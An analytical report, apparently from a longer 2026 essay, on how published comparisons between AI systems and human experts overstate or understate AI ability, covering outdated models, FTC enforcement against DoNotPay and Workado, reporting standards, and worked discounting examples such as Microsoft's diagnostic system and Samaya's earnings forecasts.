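
Despite this, about 52.5% of abstracts drew conclusions about AI in general, and the odds of doing so rose by 23% a year.

The audit by Gringras and Salahshoor reran none of the experiments, so it can't show how many conclusions a better model would have reversed. Their single index hides differences between fields, and their search probably missed about 40% of the relevant papers in the two topic areas where they checked. They used an AI model to read the papers and checked its judgements against 231 papers they had labelled themselves. Salahshoor belongs to an AI safety group, and warnings about AI are more persuasive if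 people have been underestimating it. But the pair registered their analysis plan in advance and reported results that weakened their case.

*When Technology Outruns Science* (2026) finds a similar lag with a simpler method. Across 1,864 comparative studies, the median model was 474 days old at publication. That is about two generations, since developers replace model families every six to nine months, according to *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026). The median age rose from 246 days in 2023 to 557 in 2025, then fell to 531 in 2026, so the lag in days may have stopped growing.

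### How delay, cost and default settings add up

Gringras and Salahshoor suggest several causes without estimating how much each contributes. Peer review takes months. A grant may not cover the fees for the best models, so researchers use a cheap or free version. They may also keep the default settings, which can mean no step-by-step reasoning, no tools, and one attempt with a plain prompt.

The pair use SWE-bench Verified, a test in which models fix real software bugs, to show the combined effect of these choices. The table starts from a strong model's published score and multiplies it by the share that remains after each change.

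| Change | Share of score kept | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning setting | – | 80.8% |
| Less reasoning, with the older Claude Opus 4 | 0.90 | 72.7% |
| Cheaper tier, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.88 | 64.0% |
| Weaker supporting software, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.53 | 33.9% |
| Fewer tools, with GPT-4o | 0.69 | 23.4% |
| Five further changes to the set-up | 0.42 | 9.9% |

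The drop to 33.9% comes from published scores on this test, but the later rows are estimates from the nearest available comparisons. Each of the four named changes also uses a different model, so the table can't separate the effect of an old model from that of a poor set-up. A researcher who tested GPT-4o with few tools in 2026 might report that AI fixes about a quarter of software bugs, when a well-equipped current model fixed four-fifths. Nobody would have falsified anything, but if a news report left out the model's name, readers couldn't tell that the figure understated what current AI can do.

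### Whether experts gain from low estimates

Professions gain when the public believes that AI falls short. If regulators require a doctor to approve an AI system's decisions, doctors keep the work and the fee. HackerOne similarly interpreted the ARTEMIS study in a way that served its sales.

There is much less evidence that this interest distorts the studies themselves. If sceptical researchers were choosing weak models to get the result they wanted, papers with negative conclusions would show larger gaps than papers with positive ones. Gringras and Salahshoor tested this on 12,660 papers and found that the gap was 0.29 points smaller in the negative papers, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Their test was imperfect, since the AI model that labelled conclusions as negative or positive was slightly less accurate than they had required, and they dropped a planned control for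 the authors' type of employer. Still, if researchers were widely picking weak models to discredit AI, the test would probably have shown it. Most low estimates seem to come from delays and from researchers saving money.

Professional interest is easier to see in how experts use other people's research. Whyte presented the Oxford study as evidence against AI care, although it included no doctors treating patients. He also told Owens that performing a diagnostic test isn't the practice of medicine, which he called "an art". By that definition, AI could outperform doctors on every test and still not be practising medicine.

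But doctors' interests don't always favour supervision. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., 2026), published in *The BMJ*, argues that supervision shifts responsibility for AI safety from developers to doctors, and that patients can't rely on it as a failsafe. Doctors have an interest in avoiding blame for a machine's mistakes, which here leads them to agree with part of Emanuel's argument.

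Professional bodies can also correct exaggerated claims. *RFK Jr.'s AI claims spark physician backlash* (Landi, 2026) reports that the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., said AI could give patients a second opinion "much better informed than any doctor in the country". That week McKinsey had claimed that AI could already perform 16% to 22% of US outpatient care. Although the physicians who objected had jobs to protect, they also knew what outpatient care involves.

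### Telling this bias from a vendor's

Studies that use outdated models understate AI's ability, usually by accident, whereas a vendor's selective baseline understates the ability of the human experts. Statements of competing interests help readers spot the vendor's bias, but they don't show that a university team used an old model because it was free. Readers can check the model's release date, its reasoning and tool settings, and whether the abstract refers to "AI" where the methods section names one product.

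Outdated results are also easier to check. Finding out whether Microsoft had underrated doctors took a second study with more doctors, whereas finding out whether a study underrated AI may only require running a current model on the same cases, as RAND did with its hacking challenges. The rerun can mislead if the cases and answers have since been published, because the new model may have been trained on them. Checking a result like the Oxford one, which depends on how people talk to a chatbot, would still require recruiting people again.

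Neither check works on an objection that doesn't depend on results, such as the claim that medicine is an art, which no trial could disprove. By contrast, researchers could run the blinded studies Whyte demands, and a large trial of AI-only care for a few common conditions could show him to be wrong.

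## The "robot lawyer" case and the proof a seller must hold

A company that claims in an advertisement that its AI outperforms professionals must already have evidence for the claim. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, applied this requirement to DoNotPay, a company that advertised a "robot lawyer".

### What DoNotPay claimed and what it had tested

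DoNotPay sold a chatbot subscription for $36 every two months, calling the service "the world's first robot lawyer" and offering help with contract disputes, divorce settlements, restraining orders and small claims. The FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of DoNotPay, Inc*, lists these claims and the company's grounds for them. The chief executive had spoken of wanting to replace the whole legal industry with AI. The website also credited the *Los Angeles Times* with a quotation describing the service's work as "astonishingly similar" to a human lawyer's. The quotation came from a high-school student's opinion piece on a site where young people post their own writing.

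The product was much simpler than its advertising suggested. Someone who wanted to sue over an assault gave the chatbot a short phrase about the incident. If they added questions or concerns, they got the same irrelevant reply. The service then produced a half-page letter containing the phrase, a demand for money and a warning about the cost of losing in court.

The FTC alleged that DoNotPay never tested whether its legal features worked like a human lawyer, hired no lawyers to check the output, and had not tested the documents that most of the features produced. The FTC didn't compare the chatbot with lawyers either. It charged that the company's claims were false, misleading or unsubstantiated, and it didn't have to show how good the documents were to establish that a claim was unsubstantiated.

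DoNotPay settled without admitting or denying the allegations, so no court has ruled on them. The FTC's order of January 2025 required it to pay $193,000, roughly what 900 members would have paid in a year, and to notify people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023. For 20 years it may not claim that a product works like a lawyer, or like a professional in any other field, unless it has competent and reliable evidence. The FTC defines this as objective tests or studies by qualified people, using methods that the profession accepts as accurate. For five years after it last makes a claim, the company must also keep any evidence that contradicts that claim.

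The formal order probably achieved more than a promise would have. In January 2022 DoNotPay's chief executive told the State Bar of California that the company would stop using the phrase "world's first robot lawyer", but the FTC found it still in the company's app store listings in November 2023.

### The reasonable-basis rule

The rule behind the case comes from a policy statement, FTC (1984), which says that advertisers must have a reasonable basis for any objective claim before they publish it. The FTC reasons that an objective claim implies that the advertiser has grounds for it, and that customers would rely on the claim less if they knew the advertiser had none. Making the claim without those grounds is therefore deceptive, even if it later turns out to be true.

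How much evidence counts as reasonable depends on the claim. If an advertiser writes "tests prove", it must have tests that prove the claim. For other claims, the FTC considers the kind of claim and product, the harm if the claim is false, the benefits if it is true, the cost of getting evidence, and how much evidence experts in the field would expect. A claim that a chatbot can replace a lawyer should need more evidence than a claim that it saves typing, because a bad legal document can make somebody lose a case.

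A company can't defend itself by running the test after the FTC starts asking questions. But the FTC may weigh later evidence when it decides whether to bring a case, and it often considers a complaint inappropriate if that evidence proves the claim true. That seems sensible, since a rule meant to protect customers from false claims does little good when used against true ones.

Britain and the European Union have similar rules. The British advertising industry's CAP Code requires marketers to hold documentary evidence for objective claims before they publish them. The Advertising Standards Authority, which applies the code, can have an advertisement withdrawn but can't impose fines. It publishes its rulings, including those in the advertiser's favour, so outsiders can often read what the evidence was. In the EU, the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive lets courts and regulators demand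 proof of factual claims made to consumers, and treat a claim as inaccurate if the company doesn't supply that proof.

### Workado's 98% and the FTC's 53%

Workado sold a tool that estimated whether a person or an AI system had written a piece of text. It advertised the tool to marketers, students and other writers as 98.3% accurate. The FTC's complaint in *In the Matter of Workado, LLC* traces the figure to a free model that students in Norway had built for an undergraduate thesis. They trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT, and measured 98.3% accuracy on academic text. Workado's customers mostly submitted marketing copy and other everyday writing, and the company had run no tests of its own on that kind of text.

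The students had tested the model on a mix of human and AI-written text that wasn't academic, and had published the results. Its best accuracy was 74.5%, and it recognised only 53.2% of the AI-written pieces. News reports and legal summaries mostly repeated the lower number. For example, Everything PR News' *What Is Operation AI Comply?* (2026), a guide for marketers, gives 53% as the tool's accuracy on general-purpose content.

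It is a mistake to judge Workado's tool by the 53.2% alone, because that figure covers only AI-written text. If the test set was half human and half AI, and the 74.5% overall accuracy comes from the same test, the tool correctly classified 2 × 74.5 − 53.2, or about 96%, of the human text. The FTC called the tool barely better than a coin toss at detecting AI-written text, but a coin toss would also have wrongly flagged about half of the human writing. The tool missed nearly half of the AI text but rarely flagged human writing. Workado's claim was still far from the truth, but the FTC picked the least flattering of the available numbers, which became the headline figure.

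The final order of August 2025 did not require Workado to pay anything. The company must have evidence for any claim about how well it detects AI content, and the FTC specified which records it must keep, including the test data, the steps it took to keep training data out of the tests, and its reasons for thinking the test data suit the product's expected uses. The last requirement addresses the company's mistake, and many publishers of AI benchmarks would struggle to meet it.

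The public won't necessarily see this evidence. The FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025) described a duty to post a statement of the evidence on Workado's website within a day of making a claim. The final order doesn't contain that duty, although its definitions still mention such a provision. Workado has to show its records to the FTC on request, but it can refuse to show them to a customer or a rival.

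### Cases and policy in 2026

The FTC has continued to bring such cases under a new chairman, Andrew Ferguson. DLA Piper's *FTC AI-washing action underscores enforcement in business-to-business context* (2026) counts 13 cases since 2024 in which the agency accused a company of exaggerating or inventing its use of AI. Seven of the latest eight concerned claims made to other businesses. These cases are relevant to the comparisons in medicine, law and security because the publishers of those comparisons mostly sell to hospitals, law firms and companies.

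| Case | What the company sold | Outcome in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth Cave | Business opportunities and credit repair, with "AI software" that would supposedly do most of the work | January: $48.6 million in judgments, partly suspended |
| Air AI | AI sales tools, with promises about earnings and refunds | March: $18 million judgment, largely suspended; $50,000 to pay |
| Cox Media Group and two other firms | An AI-powered "Active Listening" marketing service | August: $930,000 in total |

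CFO Dive reports that Air AI's operators couldn't pay the full judgment. The third case ended with final orders (FTC, 2026). These cases were mainly about promised earnings or what a service actually did, so they give little guidance on how to measure AI against experts. After the Workado settlement, Crowell & Moring warned in *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025) that the standard of proof for AI performance claims was still developing, and the 2026 cases don't seem to have settled it.

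In December 2025 the FTC cancelled its order against Rytr, a writing tool that customers could use to generate fake reviews. Everything PR News reports that the two remaining commissioners found no violation in the original complaint and thought the order burdened AI innovation. The decision protects companies whose customers misuse a tool, but it doesn't affect cases where a company misdescribes its own product.

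In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement about AI companies that distort their systems' answers for undisclosed ideological purposes, a practice it describes as possible deception about how suitable a system is for its tasks (FTC, 2026). Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026) distinguishes this from earlier work on exaggerated capabilities. Comments closed on 31 July. Adopting the statement wouldn't change the proof a company needs before it advertises a score.

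### Claims the rule doesn't reach

The reasonable-basis rule covers advertising, but many of the most influential statistics about AI appear elsewhere. A research paper is not normally an advertisement, so the FTC would have had difficulty acting against the MIT paper that attributed 80% of ransomware attacks to AI, even though two of its authors worked for a company that sells protection against such attacks. If that company had used the 80% figure in a sales brochure, it would have needed a reasonable basis for it. The MIT paper might have seemed to provide that basis until somebody checked it.

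Statements to investors come under securities law, which the Securities and Exchange Commission enforces. Companies can often protect forecasts by labelling them as forecasts and adding warnings. Statements to legislators have more protection. The US constitution protects the right to petition the government, and the criminal law on false statements applies only to people who know their statements are false. A laboratory or professional body that gives Congress a careless comparison in good faith therefore runs little legal risk.

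Misleading comparisons are hardest to challenge when the figures are true. Microsoft tested its diagnostic system against doctors, and the system scored 85.5% to their 20%, so the FTC's usual complaint, that a company had no test or relied on the wrong one, wouldn't fit easily. Under the FTC's policy on deception, leaving out important information can also make a claim misleading. But Microsoft disclosed in its announcement that the doctors had worked without references, and the system wasn't on sale. The people most likely to be misled were those who saw only the headline figure, often in a news report that Microsoft hadn't written.

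XBOW's later claim, which presented its security exercises as a 40-hour assessment, is closer to the Workado case, because the evidence came from a different kind of work than the claim described. Whether XBOW broke the law would depend on what its customers understood and what other evidence it had.

Outsiders also can't tell which claims the FTC has examined. The agency said in 1984 that it would rarely make these investigations public before completing them. If it finds a company's evidence adequate, the public may never learn about the investigation.

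### What STREAM asks about the people

Reporting standards are meant to show readers the evidence, but companies follow them voluntarily. *STREAM (ChemBio)* is a standard for reporting tests of dangerous chemical and biological abilities. Its developers consulted 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. They designed it for model reports, the documents that laboratories publish about a new model, and believe it would be fairly easy to extend to other fields.

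STREAM asks for the number, qualifications and recruitment of the people tested, as well as their scores, how the testers got them to perform, and how their test differed from the model's. For the model's score, it asks for a measure of uncertainty and the number of runs. A laboratory that used no human baseline must explain why and offer another comparison. It would be useful to ask Anthropic for the same about its claim that AI agents can do the work of entire teams of experienced hackers.

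The request for differences between the tests matters because AI laboratories change public benchmarks. STREAM mentions a set of questions about laboratory protocols that OpenAI converted from multiple choice to open answers for its o3 model. OpenAI had a good reason, since it wanted a harder and more realistic test, but scores from people who took the original version can't serve as a baseline for the new one.

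OpenAI's GPT-4 report, which placed the model around the 90th percentile on the bar exam, shows what a reader can learn by asking these questions. The report came out two years before STREAM, and the bar exam has nothing to do with biology, so the table is not meant to show that OpenAI broke a rule.

| What STREAM asks for | What OpenAI's GPT-4 report leaves out |
|---|---|
| Who the people were and how testers recruited them | How many test takers there were, which state and sitting they came from, and how many were retaking the exam |
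| The people's scores | Their average and spread, since the report gives only GPT-4's approximate percentile |
| Differences between the people's test and the model's | Who marked GPT-4's essays, and that they had no official rubric |
| How the people came to perform as they did | Their time limit and the ban on books, though the exam's rules are public |
| Uncertainty and number of runs | A margin of error on the bar exam score, and the number of attempts |

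The missing information in the first row did the most damage. If OpenAI had written that its percentile came from a February sitting, any lawyer could have objected on the day of the launch. Instead, Martínez had to search for the chart. The missing exam rules did almost no harm, because anyone could look them up.

Full reporting wouldn't have made the comparison fair. STREAM covers only the quality of reporting, so a laboratory could satisfy every item and still use a selective baseline. It also allows developers to withhold dangerous details from the public if an independent body sees those details and vouches for them.

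Current practice falls far short of either goal. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) combined about 102,000 published results on 5,816 models. In 96.5% of cases, the publisher had left out at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. When developers and outsiders had both reported comparable results, the outsiders gave 16.6% of these settings and the developers gave none.

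For 98.2% of the combinations of model and benchmark, only one party had published a result. Reuel and colleagues also compared results that more than one organisation had reported and found that the scores differed by more than their 5% threshold in about half of the groups. Some of those gaps must come from different set-ups rather than exaggeration. Still, a reader who sees only one publisher's score cannot tell how much it would change if another organisation ran the test.

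### Proposals for outside testing

During the Workado case, two advocacy groups, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and the Center for AI and Digital Policy, asked the FTC to make the company submit its detector to independent testers. The FTC declined. It agreed that evidence matters and can include independent tests, but considered its order sufficient. A seller in the United States can therefore meet its obligations with tests it ran itself and never published.

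In 2026, members of Congress proposed outside testing of the most capable general-purpose models. *The strongest AI bills yet*, published that December in the newsletter Transformer, described three major proposals, none of which had become law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before release, and the draft SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies.

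Evaluators with that much access could check claims that outsiders now have to take on trust. They could rerun a laboratory's own tests, and might learn how many configurations it tried before choosing one to report. They could also test unreleased models, as Britain's AI Security Institute has done by agreement. Whether hospitals or law firms would benefit depends on how much the regulator published, since they couldn't check an advertisement against results the government kept private.

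Comparisons with human experts would remain mostly unchecked. Evaluators looking for danger would test whether a model can break into a network, but would have little reason to test whether it drafts contracts as well as a solicitor. To find out, a regulator would have to recruit and pay solicitors, and even the British institute relies largely on estimates of how long experts take.

The proposals also concern models, but customers usually buy products that other companies have built on them. DoNotPay's chatbot, for example, connected to ChatGPT. Federal evaluators could have tested OpenAI's model thoroughly without learning whether DoNotPay's half-page letters were useful in small claims court.

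## How forecasters and policymakers can discount a claim

Most of the claimed advantages in this table shrank when someone changed the comparison or checked the evidence. Readers can allow for some of this in advance by applying a *discount*, a reduction in the claimed advantage before they use it in a forecast or decision.

| Claim | Publisher's interest | What somebody changed or checked | What remained |
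|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 scores in the top 10% on the bar exam | OpenAI was launching the model | Martínez compared it with first-time takers, then with people who passed | Estimated 62nd percentile, then 45th (48th in his abstract), and still a clear pass |
| MAI-DxO is four times as accurate as doctors | Microsoft sells medical software | Microsoft gave doctors references | 2.3 times as accurate |
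| An AI agent beats nine of ten penetration testers for $18 an hour | Gray Swan sells AI security | Two configurations had produced the two figures | Second place cost $59 an hour; the $18 version beat five of ten |
| XBOW matches a top tester in 28 minutes instead of 40 hours | XBOW sells automated tests | The 40 hours were an allowance, not a measured speed | Equal scores on set exercises; speed-up unknown |
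| AI did 80–90% of the work in a spying campaign | Anthropic sells models and security tools | Outsiders had no logs to check | Probably most of the hands-on work |
| Claude helped find an attack that halves HAWK's key strength | Anthropic sells models and security tools | HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day | The whole claim |
| AI drives 80% of ransomware attacks | Safe Security sells software for managing cyber risk | Critics looked for evidence of AI use | No usable figure |
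| 95% of companies get no return from AI | NANDA promotes infrastructure for AI agents | Counting only organisations that ran a pilot | 75% of those had no marked gain |
| AI does office work 100 times faster than experts | OpenAI sells the models | Adding the time to check and redo the work | 1.12 times as fast, for GPT-5 |
| AI completes 2.5% of freelance projects | Scale AI sells training data | Newer models with better set-ups | 41.3% about a year later |
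| A detector of AI text is 98.3% accurate | Workado sold it | The FTC found results for non-academic text | 74.5% at best |
| A chatbot does a lawyer's work | DoNotPay sold it | The FTC alleged that nobody had tested it | Nothing |

The direction of a claim often held up when its size did not. MAI-DxO still beat doctors who had textbooks, and most AI pilots still disappointed the companies that ran them. But GPT-5's speed-up fell from 90 times to 1.12 times, and whether GPT-4 beat people at the bar exam depends on whether those people had passed. The ransomware figure and the robot lawyer claim did not hold up in direction or size, because nobody had measured the thing claimed. The freelance figure was accurate when it came out but later became far too low.

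The kind of evidence behind a claim seems to be a better predictor of whether it will hold up than the publisher's commercial interest. Anthropic published both the HAWK attack, which experts could verify by working through the mathematics and which held up completely, and the 80–90% figure, which nobody outside the company could check. When a company had run a real test, the result usually turned out to be smaller than claimed, and when it had only counted things under a loose definition, little of the claim held up.

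Twelve cases can't show how often claims shrink in general, since each one attracted a critic, a regulator or a second study. Estimating that rate takes evidence from fields where researchers have checked large numbers of commercial claims.

### Base rates from drug trials and hospital software

The best evidence on the sponsorship effect comes from medicine. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, published in 2017, reviewed 75 papers comparing industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. The sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). If 60 of 100 independent studies favoured a drug, about 76 of 100 sponsored ones would.

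The 1.27 figure describes how often studies favour the product, not how much each one exaggerates, so dividing a claimed advantage by it would be a mistake. Nineteen of the papers examined effect sizes, but their methods differed too much for the reviewers to combine the results. Part of the 1.27 could also reflect better products, if companies drop their weakest ones before paying for a trial, though Cochrane attributes the pattern to bias.

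In the review, sponsored studies were 1.34 times as likely as other studies to reach favourable conclusions, and their conclusions matched their results less often. They did no worse on the standard checks for bias, and did better on blinding. A study with a selective baseline would also pass most of those checks, because it can be blind, complete and honestly reported even if the people in it work without their usual tools.

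In some groups of studies, nearly every result favours the sponsor. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that results favoured the sponsor in 279 of 303 trials (92%) funded only by industry, compared with 80% of trials with mixed funding. Highly cited trials probably include more successes than other trials. Still, readers should already expect a favourable result from such a trial, so seeing one should change their minds only a little. An unfavourable result is much more informative. Examples include the test OpenAI published in which a rival's model won, and Microsoft's second, less flattering comparison.

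Sponsorship doesn't always inflate reported effects. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies*, a meta-analysis of animal research on cholesterol drugs, found larger effects in the studies that industry had not funded. The sponsored studies' conclusions still favoured the drug more often (18 of 19, against 21 of 28), although chance could explain that difference. Companies may want accurate animal results because they are about to spend a great deal on human trials. An AI laboratory that tests its models for its own planning has a similar reason to be accurate, which is one argument for trusting internal evaluations more than launch announcements.

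Hospital software is a closer precedent for AI, because outsiders have rerun the same products on new patients. Epic Systems, a leading supplier of electronic health records, sells models that predict, for example, which patients will develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It reports their accuracy as an AUROC, the probability that the model gives a higher risk score to a patient who turns out to have the condition than to one who doesn't. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1.

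Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for the first version of its sepsis model. Researchers at the University of Michigan tested the model in 2021 and got 0.63. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined that study with two others, covering more than 900,000 patients, and got 0.65. It also combined outside studies of Epic's other models. The last column of the table shows how much of each model's advantage over a coin toss, which scores 0.5, survived outside testing. It is the outside score minus 0.5, divided by Epic's own score minus 0.5.

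| What the model predicts | Epic's figure | Outside figure | Share of advantage that survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death in intensive care (one outside study) | 0.90 | 0.89 | 98% |
| A patient getting worse on the ward | 0.80 | 0.79 | 97% |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 | 87% |
| Death within about a year | 0.89 | 0.76 | 67% |
| Sepsis, version 1 | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 | 51% (from the middle of the range) |
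| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 | 44% |

The median is 77%, so a reader who knew only that a vendor had published a score might take off about a quarter of the advantage. That discount would have been too large for three of these models and too small for the other three. A single average also hides large differences between hospitals, where the sepsis model's score ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. Patel and colleagues suggest ordinary causes for the shortfalls, such as training on a few hospitals whose patients differed from those elsewhere. Shortfalls can therefore occur without dishonesty, and discounting a vendor's claim doesn't mean accusing the vendor of it.

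Epic's next claim about sepsis held up. The company told researchers that version 2 of its model scored between 0.83 and 0.86. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) found scores of 0.82 to 0.92, measured per hospital visit, at four US health systems. Anyone who had halved the new figure because the old one had halved would have badly underrated the model. Epic had changed the method, and each health system had adjusted the model to its own patients.

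A good AUROC still left the hospitals with many false alarms. At a setting that caught 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of the patients flagged had sepsis. The researchers followed Epic's advice to exclude patients who developed sepsis within the first hour, before a blood count was available, and this removed 10% to 30% of the sepsis cases. The vendor's AUROC was right, but a hospital still had to check whether it measured what its nurses needed.

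### A procedure in five steps

The average discount fits so few products that it is better to correct each claim individually and use the base rate only for what can't be checked.

1. Restate the claim in full, naming the people, their tools and time, the tasks, the scoring rule and the configuration.
2. Correct the human baseline, using people who have the tools and experience that the decision assumes.
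3. Allow for the publisher having picked the best of several configurations.
4. Date the model, and look for evidence of how much newer ones have improved on that kind of work.
5. Separate direction from size. Ask how large the remaining errors would have to be to reverse the result, then give the size as a range.

Some claims fail at the first step because nobody can identify the people, tasks or scoring rule behind them. The claim about 80% of ransomware attacks is one of these, so it doesn't establish an advantage to discount. The right response is to ignore the number and go back to whatever one believed before.

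The third step needs some arithmetic. If several configurations are equally good, their scores will still differ by luck, and the best score will be too high by about

c × √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the success rate, n is the number of test cases, and c depends on how many configurations the publisher tried. For two configurations c is 0.56, for five it is 1.16, and for ten it is 1.54. The square root is the standard deviation of a score that comes from n cases. With 304 cases and a success rate of 80%, it is 2.3 points, so the best of five equal configurations would look about 2.7 points better than it is. With 56 cases the figure is 6.2 points.

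This correction is an upper limit, because configurations tested on the same cases share some of their luck, which reduces the error, and one of them may really be better. The correction matters most for small tests with many unreported attempts. A publisher can avoid the need for it by running the winning configuration again on new cases and reporting that score.

### Microsoft's diagnostic system, worked through

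Microsoft's full 2025 claim was that an ensemble of AI panels running on OpenAI's o3 correctly diagnosed 85.5% of 304 very hard cases in a simulation. The company compared this with 21 generalists who worked without references, spent about 12 minutes on each case, and correctly diagnosed 19.9% of the 56 newest cases.

Multiples are a poor way to measure that lead, because they change with what one counts. The system was 4.3 times as likely as the doctors to be right, but the doctors were 5.5 times as likely to be wrong. Nobody can be four times as accurate as doctors who score above 25%, however good the system is. The *log-odds gap* avoids both problems. It converts each success rate p to ln(p/(1 − p)) and subtracts one from the other, and its size is the same whether one counts successes or failures. For the 2025 claim,

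ln(0.855/0.145) − ln(0.199/0.801) = 1.77 + 1.39 = 3.17

after rounding at the end.

| Comparison | AI | Doctors | Multiple | Log-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, journal cases, no references | 85.5% | 19.9% | 4.3 | 3.17 |
| 2026, journal cases, no references | 83% | 22% | 3.8 | 2.85 |
| 2026, journal cases, with references | 83% | 36% | 2.3 | 2.16 |
| 2026, emergency cases | 80% | 47% | 1.7 | 1.51 |

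The gap fell by more than half from the first row to the last, but a fairer human baseline does not explain all of that drop. Between the first two rows, the AI changed from an ensemble on o3 to a single panel on GPT-5, which accounts for 0.19 of the 0.32 drop. The rest came from the doctors scoring slightly higher, on a different set of cases.

Only the drop of 0.69 from the second row to the third isolates the effect of the references, and only if the two groups of doctors were equally able. The last drop, of 0.65, comes from asking about different patients. About two-thirds of it is due to the doctors doing better on more familiar illnesses, and a third to the AI doing slightly worse. A hospital that treats ordinary emergencies should therefore start from 1.51, and a clinic that sends its most puzzling cases to the system should start from 2.16.

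Writers can easily apply a figure to the wrong category of cases. The Korean news article *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026) gives all the percentages correctly, but its subheading says the tool is 3.7 times as accurate as doctors for both rare diseases and emergencies. For emergency cases, the tool was 1.7 times as accurate.

The third step of the procedure changes little here. Microsoft had at least four set-ups running on o3 and advertised the most accurate. If four set-ups were equally accurate, picking the best score would have inflated the result by a little over two points at most. Using the 2026 figure of 83%, which comes from a single panel, already removes about that much.

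Adjusting for the model's age also changes little, which is surprising given how old GPT-5 is. Without the panel, GPT-5 did hardly better than o3 on the journal cases. A newer model may well do better, but on this evidence a forecaster shouldn't raise an estimate much to allow for that.

The direction of the gap is easier to settle than its size. The remaining flaws in the comparison would have to account for 2.16, about three times the effect of textbooks and the internet, to erase the AI's lead over generalists on the journal cases. More time per case could hardly do that. A team of specialists might, since it would only need to reach 83%, but Microsoft hasn't tested one.

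A cautious forecaster could record that a panel running on GPT-5 beats lone generalists in simulated diagnosis by between 1.5 and 2.2 in log-odds, with no estimate yet for specialist teams or real patients. According to 박, Microsoft has agreed to give researchers the benchmark's evaluation code and its method for estimating costs. That would let outsiders fill some of these gaps, starting with how newer models perform.

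### A fresh claim: Samaya against Wall Street

In October 2026 Samaya, a financial AI start-up, told Roberts, a *Fortune* journalist, that it could predict companies' quarterly results better than Wall Street's analysts. Roberts arranged a test and reported it in *I tested an AI startup that claimed it could beat Wall Street* (2026). Samaya sent forecasts for 50 large companies at least a day before each published its results, and Roberts compared them with Bloomberg's consensus, the average of analysts' estimates. Samaya was closer for 40 of the 50.

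Samaya sells to banks and hedge funds and has raised $43 million, so it gains from the result, and *Fortune* gains from a good story. But the test was better than most that AI companies run on themselves, because Samaya had to commit to its answers before anybody knew the correct ones. It therefore could not have memorised the answers or picked the best configuration afterwards.

The restated claim is that in one season, on one chosen measure per company (revenue or earnings per share), Samaya's forecast was closer than the consensus for 40 of 50 companies (80%). The 95% confidence interval runs from about 67% to 89%. If the two had been equally accurate, the chance of Samaya being closer for at least 40 companies would have been less than 1 in 80,000.

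Those calculations treat the 50 companies as independent tests, although they reported within two weeks of each other, in the same economy. If a strong quarter lifted many of them at once, one good guess about the economy could have won several comparisons. If the 50 companies are equivalent to only 25 independent tests, the interval widens to between 61% and 91%, which still excludes 50%. The start-up may also have sought publicity only because its private trials had gone well, since it would probably not have called a journalist if they had gone badly.

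Analysts' consensus earnings estimates are a weak human baseline because they aren't purely attempts to be accurate. Roberts (2026), in *Why companies’ earnings always seem to ‘beat’ consensus estimates*, describes how companies nudge analysts towards low estimates that the companies can then beat. After Microsoft's leaders gave a gloomy briefing in the 1990s, an analyst congratulated Bill Gates and Steve Ballmer on scaring everybody, and the two high-fived. Analysts also herd. The head of research at Zacks, which compiles consensus figures, told Roberts that an analyst with a strong view will usually move it towards everyone else's because "there is safety in numbers".

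A very crude method can beat an estimate that is usually too low. A forecaster without AI who adds one cent to every consensus figure for earnings per share will be closer than the consensus whenever the company beats it by a cent or more. Roberts notes that in 1997 the seven companies at the top of *Fortune*'s list of most admired firms had each missed the consensus fewer than five times in five years, so each had met or beaten it in at least 16 of 20 quarters. If most of those were beats, adding a cent would have given a closer forecast than the consensus about 80% of the time, the same rate as Samaya.

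Samaya did more than raise the consensus estimates. It correctly forecast that Verizon's revenue would be below the consensus. It put Palantir's revenue at $2.30 billion, when analysts expected $2.18 billion and the actual figure was $2.31 billion. It also went below the consensus for Yum Brands, but the company beat the estimate. Still, the win count can't separate forecasting skill from a correction that anyone could make. For UPS, the consensus was $1.62, Samaya's forecast was $1.65, and the result was $1.67. Raising the consensus by 2.5% would have given $1.66, closer than either forecast.

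The consensus is close to the right baseline for an investor, because share prices react when a company beats or misses it, although investors who know it is biased presumably already expect a small beat. For the claim that AI forecasts earnings better than people can, it works as a selective baseline, even though Samaya didn't create the bias. Analysts who faced no penalty for disagreeing with their peers, and didn't need to stay friendly with the companies, might do much better.

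Roberts argues that AI has an advantage because executives can't pressure it, but this is only partly true of Samaya, which learns from company filings and interview transcripts, some of them in executives' own words. Its chief executive, Maithra Raghu, is considering adding analysts' notes to the training data, but worries that the AI would learn the analysts' urge to agree.

I would barely discount the narrow claim that Samaya beat the consensus, but I would suspend judgement on the size of any advantage over good human forecasters.

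A second season of results would help, but a better baseline would help more. Samaya could publish its error for each company beside the error of the consensus forecast raised by that company's average beat over the past two years. If Samaya were still more accurate about 80% of the time, its claim would be much stronger.

### Whether readers already discount too much

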